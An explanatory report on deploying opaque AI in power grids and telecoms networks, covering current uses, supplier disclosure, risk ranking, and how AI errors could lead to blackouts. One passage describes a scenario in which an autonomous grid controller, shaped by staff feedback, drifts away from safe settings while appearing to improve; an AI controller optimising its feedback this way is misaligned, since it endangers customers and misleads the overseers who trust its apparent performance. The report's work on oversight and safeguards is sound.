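# Opaque AI in power grids and telecoms networks: the risks of deploying it and whether using less of it lowers them

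## How power grids and telecoms networks use AI, and what makes it opaque

Electricity grids and telecoms networks are critical infrastructure because their failure endangers life or halts much of ordinary activity. The companies that run them, known as operators, have used computers to monitor and control their equipment for decades. More recently, many have added artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from patterns in data rather than following rules written by an engineer. It forecasts demand, looks for failing equipment and suggests actions to control-room staff. In some places it also changes settings on live equipment without prior human approval.

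Some of this software is opaque, meaning that the people responsible for it cannot trace its outputs to reasons, or that its supplier has not told them how it works and where it stops working. When an opaque tool goes wrong, it can do more damage in a power grid or telecoms network than it would sorting an office's email, because of how grids and telecoms networks work.

### Keeping a power grid running

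A grid joins power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries to customers through high-voltage transmission lines, substations (where transformers change the voltage and switches connect or disconnect lines) and local distribution wires. It stores very little energy of its own, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. Frequency is the gauge of whether it does. Alternating current reverses direction at a steady rate, 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and on most grids the speed of large spinning generators sets that rate. When a power station fails, the remaining machines supply the missing energy out of their own rotation and slow down. To a first approximation the frequency falls at

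f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × E) hertz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the energy stored in the spinning machines. Take a 60-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. If it suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of generation, its frequency starts to drop by 0.3 hertz every second. Automatic controls on other generators and on batteries have to respond within seconds, long before anyone in a control room has worked out what happened.

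Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, varies from place to place, whereas frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid. Operators keep voltage within a set range by adjusting nearby generators, transformers and other devices. A region's supply can collapse if voltage falls too low, and equipment disconnects itself or burns out if it rises too high.

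Because lines and power stations can fail, operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component. Engineers call this the N-1 rule. A line that could carry 1,000 megawatts may normally carry only 600, to leave room for the power that would shift onto it if a neighbouring line failed.

Protective relays act fastest. A relay measures current and voltage at one spot, and when the readings suggest a fault, such as a tree touching a power line, it signals a circuit breaker to open, typically within a tenth of a second. Most relays don't take account of conditions elsewhere on the grid.

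Slower decisions go through the control room. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The data arrive through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, and some are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator calculates the most plausible voltages and flows across the whole network. Contingency analysis uses those estimates to simulate possible failures and shows control-room staff which ones would overload part of the network, so that they can rearrange generation or switch lines beforehand. Both steps use conventional mathematics rather than machine learning. Choi and colleagues report that state estimation typically finishes within 60 seconds and solves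 about 99.9% of cases, which would be hard for any AI replacement to match.

Control-room staff can get more alarms than they can handle. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission staff, who see about 1,000 alarms on an average day, can face more than 100,000 in an emergency such as the Texas winter storm of 2021. Much of the case for using AI in control rooms starts from this overload.

### Keeping a telecoms network running

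In a mobile network, antennas on masts and rooftops exchange signals with phones. Fibre or microwave links connect these radio sites to the core, a set of computers often housed in only a few data centres. The core checks subscribers' identities, tracks roughly where their phones are, and connects calls and data sessions. Landline and broadband customers connect over separate lines but depend on much of the same equipment deeper in the operator's network.

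Routers carry traffic between sites, the core and other companies' networks. Each router uses a table of routes to choose where to send each packet of data next. Routers keep their tables current by announcing to each other which destinations they can reach, so a wrong announcement can spread well beyond the router that sent it.

Signalling is the traffic a network uses to manage itself, as opposed to the calls and data its customers send. Switching on a phone sets off signalling messages that register it with the core network, and dialling a number sets off more. If signalling fails, nobody can make a call, even if every mast has power and a working transmitter. For an emergency call, the network also has to recognise the number, give the call priority and deliver it to the right answering centre, preferably with the caller's location. In many countries a phone with no signal from its own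 operator can place an emergency call over a competitor's network.

Staff in a telecoms network operations centre watch alarms and traffic much as grid control-room staff do, but the system they manage is largely software. A configuration change can reach thousands of devices within minutes. Telecoms operators were automating such changes long before machine learning arrived, which probably helps explain why they have gone further than grid operators in letting AI act.

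### What the AI does, and how much of it is in service

An advisory system makes recommendations for a person to decide and act on, while an acting system changes equipment or network settings without prior human approval. Nearly all the grid AI that North American operators have publicly described is advisory, and much of it is not in service.

Forecasting models are the most established type. They use past demand, weather and similar data to predict a later value. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, describes two that are in use in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power very large, flexible customers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each averages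 the outputs of seven trained models, and a neural network (layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training) adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather.

A grid operator may drop a forecasting model even if it is accurate. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, tested a machine-learning forecast of the power it exchanges with its neighbours. The model did exceptionally well on some of the connections, but PJM ended the project because its team were volunteers with other jobs and nobody had time to maintain the model (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*).

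An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags readings that differ. ERCOT is building one to find the faulty input data behind odd market prices. Under its current hand-written rules, some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. PJM tried a detector on local demand data. It could show a storm crossing the map, but the flags gave staff no guidance on what to do, and PJM dropped it. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by PSRC, a committee of relay engineers, lists neural networks among emerging applications for detecting high-impedance faults. High-impedance faults, such as a fallen wire on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect.

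A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the highest score. Of all the types, it can most easily act without a person. On North American grids it still appears to be at the research stage. ERCOT mentions it only as a possible technique, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has worked on a version for real-time emergency control called HADREC.

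Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what comes next. Grid operators have begun with office tasks. PJM piloted a chatbot that answered staff questions about its manuals and tariff, and judged it imperfect but promising. The best-known attempt to bring a language model into the control room is eGridGPT, a prototype from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). NREL's first report on it describes the work as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. According to NLR's *eGridGPT*, the system analyses operating procedures, suggests actions, tests them on a digital twin (a physics-based simulation of the grid) and recommends one. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* lists the obstacles to such tools: confidentiality agreements restrict access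 to training data, utilities' security rules prevent the tools from running in the cloud, and their training data lacks extreme events. The last obstacle is the most serious, because staff would most want help in an emergency.

An agent is AI software that carries out a task of several steps, calling on other programs to do so. The most advanced publicly known use of agents is at the California Independent System Operator (California ISO). Its staff review requests to take lines and power stations out of service, mostly for planned work, and more than 700 new requests arrive every day. The industry calls these outages, although customers normally keep their power. When Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described the system in mid-2025, staff were still testing its four agents one at a time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, written after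 a 2026 engineering conference by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, reports that it is now in production. Each night, according to Khuhro, it works through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It also answers questions about procedures with citations, and reviewers still make the final decisions. His results are mostly about speed, and he doesn't give the rates of missed problems or false warnings, which someone would need before approving a similar system.

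Other agents remain in laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory has created GridMind as a co-pilot for grid staff. In July 2026 PNNL (2026) announced a project with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools in a laboratory control centre. One reason it gives is that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, too fast for people or existing protection systems. PNNL also says a person will make the final, informed decision, but nobody can decide that quickly, so its argument about speed supports systems that act without waiting for a person.

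Telecoms networks use AI for some of the same tasks as power grids, but in different proportions. According to a comment in NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, the fastest returns come from energy management, fault prediction, capacity planning and correcting configuration drift (settings that no longer match the approved version). Fault prediction and capacity planning are advisory. Saving energy at a radio site usually means switching off part of its capacity in quiet hours, and correcting a configuration means changing settings on live equipment. Systems that do either go from advising to acting once the operator stops requiring a person to approve each change.

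TM Forum, an industry association, grades this progress from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Its *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* describes Level 4 as a shift from automation that people define in advance to autonomous decision-making. Operators claim to have reached Level 4 in specific parts of their networks. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, which covers TM Forum's work of March 2026, names China Mobile as an early adopter that reports steep cuts in maintenance costs and repair times.

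Surveys appear to disagree about how many telecoms operators run highly autonomous networks. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that 6% of operators reported Level 4, with an average of 1.9 across the parts of the network. In Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, 20% of operators claimed Level 4 or 5. In NVIDIA's survey, 88% of organisations placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked, since Bain counted operators that had reached the level in select domains, and a company could qualify with one highly automated domain and the rest of its network run manually. The respondents graded themselves, and all three firms sell technology or advice to the industry. The scale also measures how much work has passed from people to software, so a high grade could reflect either a learned model or an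 ordinary script. The surveys therefore show only that a minority of telecoms operators say they run highly autonomous systems in parts of their networks, and nobody has published a count of how many of those systems use AI.

### How close the software sits to the equipment

Engineers separate office computing from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre led the work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), joint government advice on putting AI into OT, published on 3 December 2025. They had seven partners: the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and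 the United Kingdom.

The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to older statistical and rule-based automation. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether a given use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways of failing safely. CISA states that the document imposes no requirements and that any action under it is voluntary, so a supplier's claim to follow it does not show legal compliance.

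The agencies classify AI uses using the Purdue model, a scheme from industrial engineering that sorts a company's computers by their distance from the physical process. Most of the AI uses below are CISA's examples. The telecoms column is only an analogy, since a router is both a computer and a piece of field equipment.

| Purdue level | On a power grid | Nearest telecoms counterpart | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
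| 0: field devices | Sensors, circuit breakers | Antennas, amplifiers, fibre links | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Protective relays, remote terminal units | Controllers at a radio site, routers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervision | Displays and SCADA for one substation | Software that manages one area's equipment | Early warning of equipment trouble |
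| 3: wider supervision | The main control room | The network operations centre | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to staff, ERCOT's forecasts |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Office and planning systems | Planning, billing, customer service | Document search such as PJM's chatbot, workflow tools |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data copied out of the operational network. The California ISO system doesn't fit this pattern well. It uses language models, but one of its agents does Level 3 work, continuously monitoring critical outages and alerting staff as conditions change. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

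A low number means few steps separate the software's output from a physical effect, but it does not measure harm. A bad forecast at Level 3 can lead staff to misjudge a whole region's reserves, while a faulty model at Level 1 may trip a single line.

### What makes these systems opaque

People use "opaque" for several problems, and fixing one does little to fix another. CISA separates explainability, the ability to say why a system gave a particular output, from transparency, which is openness about how a system was built and how it operates. Transparency also depends on the audience, since a supplier can withhold information from an operator, and an operator can withhold it from its regulator.

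Some models are opaque even to the people who built them. One of the seven forecasting methods that ERCOT averages is a decision tree, a chain of if-then questions that an engineer can read from top to bottom. ERCOT's neural network for extreme weather instead produces its forecast through a long series of multiplications by numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a reason. Walter and colleagues warn that such outputs can be "difficult or impossible to explain", which they attribute to the lack of discrete code producing deterministic outputs. That explanation is slightly off, because a trained network can return the same answer to the same input every time and still be unreadable. It lacks a rule that a person could follow, and giving the operator all the code and trained numbers would not supply one. Researchers have developed methods for explaining such models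 after the fact, but CISA calls it an open question whether these methods are adequate for OT.

Other systems are opaque because the supplier could explain them but has not. Equipment suppliers now build AI into their devices, and CISA gives the example of models that predict grid frequency. The guidance warns that unless the supplier is open about a product, an operator may not know that it makes outside connections or alters standard engineering procedures. The model inside might be simple enough for an engineer to understand if the supplier disclosed it. Grids had this problem before AI. Solar farms connect through inverters, electronic devices that turn their output into alternating current, and Choi and colleagues note that the industry treats its models of large solar inverters as black boxes, which can lead to unexpected behaviour in a disturbance. Contracts that require suppliers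 to disclose how their products work can considerably reduce this kind of opacity.

The last problem is that regulators and the public may not know a system is in use. An official investigating a failed emergency call may never have heard of the model a mobile operator uses to switch off radio capacity at night, even if the operator's own engineers understand it thoroughly. Fully hidden deployments are hard to cite, but partly hidden ones are easy to find. ERCOT says in one passage of a document that it has already deployed machine learning to detect market anomalies and in another that it is still developing the tool, so an outsider who reads the whole document cannot tell whether the detector is running.

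## Finding the AI in a network and ranking what its errors could do

Anyone deciding whether a grid or telecoms network may use opaque AI first needs an inventory of the AI in it, because an operator can't restrict systems it doesn't know it has. The next step is to rank those systems by how much harm their errors could do, so that the most dangerous get attention first.

### How AI gets into a network

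*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, describes three ways AI reaches an electric utility. A utility can build a model itself, buy a tool that already contains one, or install field devices with AI inside, such as smart meters, and many utilities do all three.

How the AI entered the network affects how much the utility knows about it. If the utility built the model, it employs or once employed the people who trained it. If it bought a tool, the brochure probably mentions AI but may not list which functions use it. Field devices are the easiest to miss, because the purchasing department may have bought them as meters. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI models can forecast demand, adjust voltage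 and detect faults at the meter. Not all of those devices will run AI, but a utility that owns some of them needs to find out which do.

The same AI system can also be built in-house at one company and supplied from outside at another. Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it as a service to other rural electric cooperatives. Dairyland can ask its own engineers how VoltWrite works, but the other cooperatives have to ask Dairyland.

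Small utilities are in the weakest position. According to Stewart and colleagues, they tend to buy products and rely on outside services, and often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change anything. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report similar gaps in money and technical staff in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. Their report came out of a June 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with officials, researchers and companies from five sectors, including energy and communications. They also found that nobody knew how many energy companies were using AI, or for what.

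Some small utilities are probably running AI without knowing it, though neither report includes this claim. A supplier can add a model in a routine software update, and a utility with two IT staff and a standard contract would have little reason to notice.

An inventory should list AI components and any other components that rely on them, as CISA advises. For example, a program that schedules power stations might contain no AI but automatically read a neural network's demand forecast every five minutes. A bad forecast would go straight into the schedule, so the scheduling program belongs in the inventory too. Each entry should record the supplier and version, the data the system reads, what uses its output, how to switch it off and what takes over when it is off.

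Each entry also needs the name of a person responsible for it. One participant at the Georgetown workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives toss around. If nobody is responsible for an entry, it will probably be out of date after the supplier's next update.

Operators can find some of the AI in their networks themselves. CISA recommends logging traffic to AI services, and these logs can reveal a product that sends data to an outside model. A model that runs entirely inside a relay or router produces no such traffic, so the operator depends on the supplier to disclose it.

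### What to demand of suppliers, and what a refusal should mean

The most basic demand is for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. CISA argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). An ordinary bill of materials might still list a model as just another file, without describing what it does badly.

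The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a fuller list for AI in May. It covers who produced the model, including any company that later modified it, which earlier model it came from, its version, its known weaknesses and the outside services with which the system exchanges data. It also includes a hash, a short code that is computed from the model file and changes if the file does. An operator can use the hash to check that the model in its substation is the one it tested.

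The G7 list is voluntary, although the group notes that some countries' laws may already require parts of it. It supplements the ordinary software bill of materials, which CISA and its partners updated in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, so an operator should ask for both. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, expects the AI list to change as the technology does, so a long contract should refer to whichever edition is current.

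A bill of materials can show that a fault-finding tool contains a particular neural network, but it can't show why the model located a fault on the wrong side of a river.

CISA tells operators to make several other demands of suppliers, but it doesn't say what to do when a supplier refuses. A sensible rule is for operators to assume the worst possible answer and buy the product only if they could tolerate it.

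| What to demand | Why it matters | What a refusal should mean |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the AI features and a bill of materials | The operator can't inventory or test a model it doesn't know about | Assume any function may use AI, and keep the product out of work where an error could endanger life or cut off many customers |
| Where the model runs, and whether the product works without the supplier's cloud | A broken connection or a bankrupt supplier could disable it | Don't buy it for anything staff need during a blackout or network outage |
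| Notice when the supplier learns that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action | Another customer may run into the problem first | Don't let the product act, and use its advice only where staff can check it independently |
| A way for the operator to disable the AI features | Staff need to be able to stop a misbehaving model without losing the rest of the product | Don't buy it if it can change equipment or network settings |
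| What the supplier does with the operator's data | Operational data can help an attacker, and a supplier may use it to train other models | Don't give it sensitive data, even if that makes it useless |

Suppliers may have good commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, but none of these demands requires them to hand over a model's weights or code. Some suppliers can't answer because they bought the model from another company and never asked. That is more forgivable than refusing to answer, but the operator still lacks the information and should make the same decision as it would after a refusal.

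A small utility may have only one available supplier. It could still buy the product with the AI features disabled, under a contract that bars the supplier from enabling them in an update. It could also vet products jointly with other utilities, which Crichton and colleagues list as one way companies can help each other. Or it could keep its existing tools, since CISA advises operators to consider whether an established tool already meets the need before they turn to AI.

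### How Idaho National Laboratory ranks the consequences

After making the inventory, the operator has to decide which entries to worry about. Stewart and colleagues propose a method for electric utilities that begins with three ways an AI system can fail its users.

Availability is the share of time the system works. If a utility loses its fault-location tool, staff can probably find the fault by hand, but losing the system that manages the response to a power cut could leave customers without power for longer. Accuracy is how often the output is right, including when conditions are unusual or the data is poor. A wrong fault location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place. Delay is the time from measurement to usable output. Software that detects a falling power line has to work fast enough to prevent a wildfire, but a planning study can take much longer.

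The authors then take a list of ten kinds of attack on machine-learning systems from OWASP, a software security organisation. The list includes feeding a model false inputs and corrupting its training data. For each use of AI, they consider what could happen if each attack succeeded or the system failed in that way, and they judge the result against nine criteria:

- ability to serve load, meaning how many customers lose power (from one home to a whole region) and for how long
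- safety, up to loss of life
- integrity of the OT equipment, from a quick return to service to full replacement
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- cost, from a small loss to the utility's bankruptcy
- reliability, as standard outage statistics measure it
- reputation and customer satisfaction
- ability to reason about the system, meaning how complicated it becomes, and how long it takes, to work out what is going on.

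Opacity affects the last criterion most directly. Two systems might cause the same power cut, but if staff can't work out why one of them did, they will find it harder to tell whether that system is about to cause another.

Each use then gets a colour. The authors give four worked examples, one for each colour.

| Use of AI | Ranking | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Green: lowest | False temperature or vibration readings lead staff to service equipment too early or not at all |
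| Validation of models and shared data | Yellow: moderate | Mislabelled data leads the utility to accept a faulty model |
| Fault location | Orange: moderate to high | Electrical noise disguises the position of a fault and delays repairs |
| Autonomous grid control | Red: highest | Corrupted frequency readings cause the system to split the grid or reconnect a line when it shouldn't |

These rankings are the authors' qualitative judgements. They didn't measure how often any of these systems fails, and they don't publish a formula for combining nine criteria into one colour. The colours also don't reflect how likely an attack is to succeed. The authors warn that a use they rank as moderate could be high in another utility, depending on how that utility has integrated the AI and how much it relies on it.

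A green rating for predictive maintenance, for example, makes sense if engineers still inspect the transformers and the grid can survive the loss of one. If the utility has cut inspections because the AI seems to be doing well, a missed warning matters much more, and green is probably too lenient.

Anyone who wants to use the authors' longer table, which covers 11 uses of AI, should check it first. The descriptions under cybersecurity operations are about thermostats and household demand, and seem to belong under customer load management. The ranking is still a useful starting point, mainly because it makes a utility write down what it is afraid of. (The authors also apply the criteria to the harm of not using AI, which bears on any decision to withdraw it.)

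### How much authority the system has

The Idaho colours combine how bad an error would be with how easily someone could stop it. Autonomous grid control ranks above fault location partly because its work is more dangerous and partly because it can act without anyone's agreement. It helps to rate the two separately. An operator can first rate the harm an error would cause if nobody caught it, then record the system's authority on a five-step scale.

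| Authority | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | The system supplies information, and staff work out what to do | Southern California Edison's chatbot Orca, which answers engineers' questions about devices on the utility's own telecoms network |
| Recommends | It proposes an action, and staff decide and carry it out | An assistant that suggests which lines to switch after a fault |
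| Acts after approval | Staff approve the action, and the software carries it out | A switching plan that runs when someone clicks "accept" |
| Acts unless vetoed | It announces a change and makes it after a delay unless someone objects | A radio site that powers down in ten minutes unless staff cancel |
| Acts alone | It makes the change, and staff find out afterwards, if at all | Entergy Louisiana's automatic rerouting of power |

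Systems that inform or recommend are advisory. Systems that act on their own, or that act unless someone vetoes them, are acting systems. A system that acts after approval falls between the two, because the approver makes the decision only if they actually consider the proposed action.

Entergy's system shows why a utility might want to give AI more authority. Stewart and colleagues relay a report that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of outage by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. They don't say how often it rerouted power wrongly, so these figures measure only its benefits.

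The Idaho authors recommend keeping a person in control of actions that could do serious harm and allowing more autonomy elsewhere. They suggest that a system that writes text messages about power cuts can run by itself, but one that controls a transmission breaker should have human supervision. They would start with human approval, then automate specific functions after a successful trial, such as one in which 99% of recommendations were correct.

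How strict that threshold is depends on the number of recommendations and on which ones are wrong. At the California ISO's volume of more than 500 outage requests a night, a system that was right 99% of the time would still make about five mistakes a night, and a trial in calm weather wouldn't show whether the mistakes cluster in storms. CISA is more cautious and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before staff know about them.

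### A fault on a power line

Suppose a storm brings down a wire on a local power line that serves 2,000 customers in four sections. The breaker at the substation opens, and everyone on the line loses power. Staff want to isolate the damaged section and restore the other three. The wire is down in section two, but the AI tool places the fault in section three.

If someone switches the line based on that estimate, they will isolate section three and restore power to section two, where the wire is. The relay should then trip the breaker again, but ordinary relays miss some high-impedance faults. If this is one of them, the wire will stay live in the street.

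This is a small event on most of the nine criteria, because a couple of thousand customers wait longer for power and the cost is modest. On safety, however, the worst case is a death by electrocution. An operator should let the worst criterion set the colour rating, because mild scores on the other eight don't offset that risk. Idaho's orange rating fits a tool whose mistakes delay repairs and misdirect crews, but a tool whose estimates determine where power is restored should be rated red.

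The tool's authority affects how likely the error is to get that far. If it only informs staff, a crew drives to section three, finds nothing and loses an hour. If it recommends a switching plan, or needs approval to carry one out, staff can compare the plan with phone calls from people in section two who have seen the wire. If it acts unless staff veto the plan within 60 seconds, they have only that long to make the comparison, during a storm. If it acts alone, the wire could be live again before anyone phones.

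### Switching off radio capacity at night

The Idaho criteria are for electricity, but they can be adapted fairly easily, for example to a mobile operator that uses a model to switch off part of its radio capacity at 5,000 sites in quiet hours. "Ability to serve load" becomes the ability to carry calls and data, and failed emergency calls count under safety.

The model has learned that suburbs are quiet at two in the morning, so it could wrongly cut capacity there on a night when a river floods and thousands of people try to phone at once. This error should be rated red unless something other than the model keeps basic coverage on, because people may be unable to call for help. All 5,000 sites use the same model, so if it misjudges the flood at one site, it is likely to misjudge it at the neighbouring sites that were supposed to be the backup. Yellow would seem fair if the model had cut capacity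 at only one site, since neighbouring sites would probably take up much of the traffic.

The other two performance attributes also matter here. If the model crashes after switching capacity off, that capacity may stay off until someone notices. If the model takes 20 minutes to detect the surge, it may respond correctly but too late.

The operator could require approval for every change, but switching each site off and on again makes 10,000 decisions a night. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 28 hours to approve them. In practice, staff would approve a general policy once and let the model apply it alone each night, though they may describe this as human oversight.

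### When approval becomes a formality

A system can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. If an assistant makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check properly, checking them all would take more than 16 hours. Staff will start by checking only the ones that look odd. After a few months in which nearly all the recommendations turn out fine, they may check hardly any. They would still have to approve each one, and the manual would still describe the system as advisory, but its outputs would reach the equipment much as they would if it acted alone. CISA warns that relying on AI in this way can also make staff lose the skills they would need to do the work themselves.

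Managers can unintentionally speed this up by setting a target for response times, adding a button that approves everything on the screen, or asking staff to write a justification when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Each change is reasonable on its own, but it makes approving a recommendation easier than rejecting it.

The operator's own records can show whether this has happened. The time staff take to approve proposals is more revealing than the approval rate, which would also be high for a good system. If a check needs five minutes and the typical approval comes after four seconds, staff usually aren't doing the check. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users, which lets a reviewer see what the software proposed, who approved it and how quickly. If the logs show that staff approve almost everything within seconds, the inventory should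 list the system as one that acts alone, however the supplier or the manual describes it.

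## How an AI error could become a blackout

A wrong output from an AI system cuts off electricity only if it leads to a physical change, such as too few power stations running or a breaker opening on the wrong line, and the grid's spare capacity and automatic defences then fail to absorb that change. Most errors probably cause no outage. The dangerous ones start a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads or disconnects others in turn.

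Opacity does harm after an AI error, by making it harder for staff to work out what went wrong, stop it happening again and get the power back on. It usually doesn't cause the error itself, and an opaque neural network may well be more accurate than a model an engineer can follow.

### A forecast that leaves too little in reserve

Operators decide hours ahead which power stations to run, so they rely on forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Stewart and colleagues list errors in these forecasts among the operational risks of AI, because such errors can leave a grid short of reserves.

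Suppose an AI model forecasts that demand will peak at 50 gigawatts, and the grid operator schedules 53 gigawatts of supply, leaving 3 in reserve. Demand turns out to be 1 gigawatt higher than forecast, and another model has overestimated evening wind power by 1 gigawatt, so only 1 gigawatt of reserve remains before any equipment has failed. If a 1.3-gigawatt power station then fails, the grid is 0.3 gigawatts short, and frequency falls until automatic equipment disconnects some customers. This small, deliberate blackout, called load shedding, prevents a much larger one.

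A forecasting error is the slowest route to a blackout and the easiest to interrupt. Staff can see demand climbing above the forecast during the afternoon and start more power stations, import electricity or ask large customers to use less. The risk is greatest when several forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

Averaging several models, as ERCOT does with seven, helps less than one might expect if the models make the same mistakes. When n models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

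√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

times that of a single model. For seven models with unrelated errors, this comes to 0.38. If the correlation is 0.8, perhaps because all seven use the same weather forecast, it comes to 0.91, so the other six models have removed only 9% of the error. Their agreement could still make staff more confident than they should be.

Opacity matters less here than in the other routes, because extra reserve covers a forecast error whatever its cause. But it does make it harder for staff to judge how long the error will last. If a simple model was wrong because someone entered a temperature three degrees too low, staff can correct the temperature and run the model again. With a neural network, they may have to experiment with the inputs to find out what it is responding to, and meanwhile guess how much reserve to buy for the next day.

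### Conditions the model has never seen

A model can also lose accuracy because the grid has changed since the model was trained, which is known as drift. Data centres are a likely cause. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's demand depends on how much computing its users want, rather than on the weather or the time of day, which forecasters have traditionally relied on.

The usual accuracy figures can hide drift. Suppose a model's forecasts are normally off by 2%, but start to be off by 20% in one hour out of every hundred. The average error rises only to about 2.2%, which a manager reading a monthly report might not notice. But there would be about seven of those bad hours a month, and they could all fall in the same heatwave.

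Rare events are harder still, because there is little data to learn from. A utility might have records of only a dozen transformer failures, so developers often add simulated examples. Stewart and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in a simulation can add up to around 10%, and that researchers tend to leave out cases they haven't thought of. A model trained on such data may also recommend actions that break physical limits, such as the requirement that voltage stay within 5% of its normal value. The model may have learned those limits from patterns in the data, but nothing forces its recommendations to stay within them.

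Conventional tools can miss new kinds of failure too. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal suffered a type of blackout that was new to Europe. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that all the grid operators' coordination calculations that morning had shown the system could survive the loss of any one component. An AI system trained on Europe's past blackouts would have had no example of this type. Conventional calculations still have an advantage, because an engineer can read them and see which failures they leave out.

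Opacity also makes this kind of fault hard to correct. An engineer who finds a bad rule in ordinary software can rewrite it. A neural network has no such rule, so someone has to collect examples of the new conditions, retrain the network and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. If the model belongs to a supplier, the utility has to wait for the supplier to do this.

Retraining can itself make an AI controller less safe. In one of Stewart and colleagues' scenarios, staff give an autonomous controller feedback that encourages it to smooth out brief disturbances. The feedback gradually moves the controller away from the settings that keep the grid robust, but each adjustment would look like an improvement until a serious disturbance occurred.

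### Bad readings and silent alarms

Even a good model can give bad advice if its data is wrong. A sensor may break, a communications link may keep repeating an old reading, or an attacker may falsify measurements. False data could immediately make a control system operate the grid incorrectly, or cause small errors that cost money for months before anyone notices.

Comparing readings from different sensors helps distinguish a faulty sensor from a real disturbance. A dip that only one sensor shows is probably a sensor fault, while a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole grid is probably real. Conventional state estimators make such comparisons, but an AI tool that takes its data directly from the sensors may not.

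Suppose an AI tool suddenly recommends disconnecting a major line. The readings might be wrong, the model might be wrong, or the line might be in danger. Staff should ignore the recommendation in the first two cases and follow it in the third. If they can't find out which readings led to the recommendation, they have to check the line some other way, and they may not have time.

Missing information can be as dangerous as false information. At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the control-room software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped delivering alarms. Its SCADA system was still collecting much valid data, according to BTW Media, but staff didn't know the alarms had failed, so they didn't start monitoring the grid effectively by hand. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), an investigation by NERC, North America's grid reliability body, found that staff took more than 90 minutes to begin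 suspecting a problem. If they had known earlier, they could have warned neighbouring operators to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely.

The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* estimates that it affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

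AI did not cause this blackout. The alarm software was conventional, and its failure was one of several causes. Investigators also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, trees it had let grow too close to its lines, and weak support from the organisations meant to monitor the wider grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable, and its most urgent recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for breaking them.

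An AI alarm tool could fail in a similar way and be harder to catch. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission staff normally see about 60 alarms every 90 minutes, so 90 minutes without any should make someone suspicious. But an AI alarm filter is meant to hide most alarms, so staff would expect a quiet screen. Unless they can see what the filter has hidden and why, they may not notice that it has stopped working.

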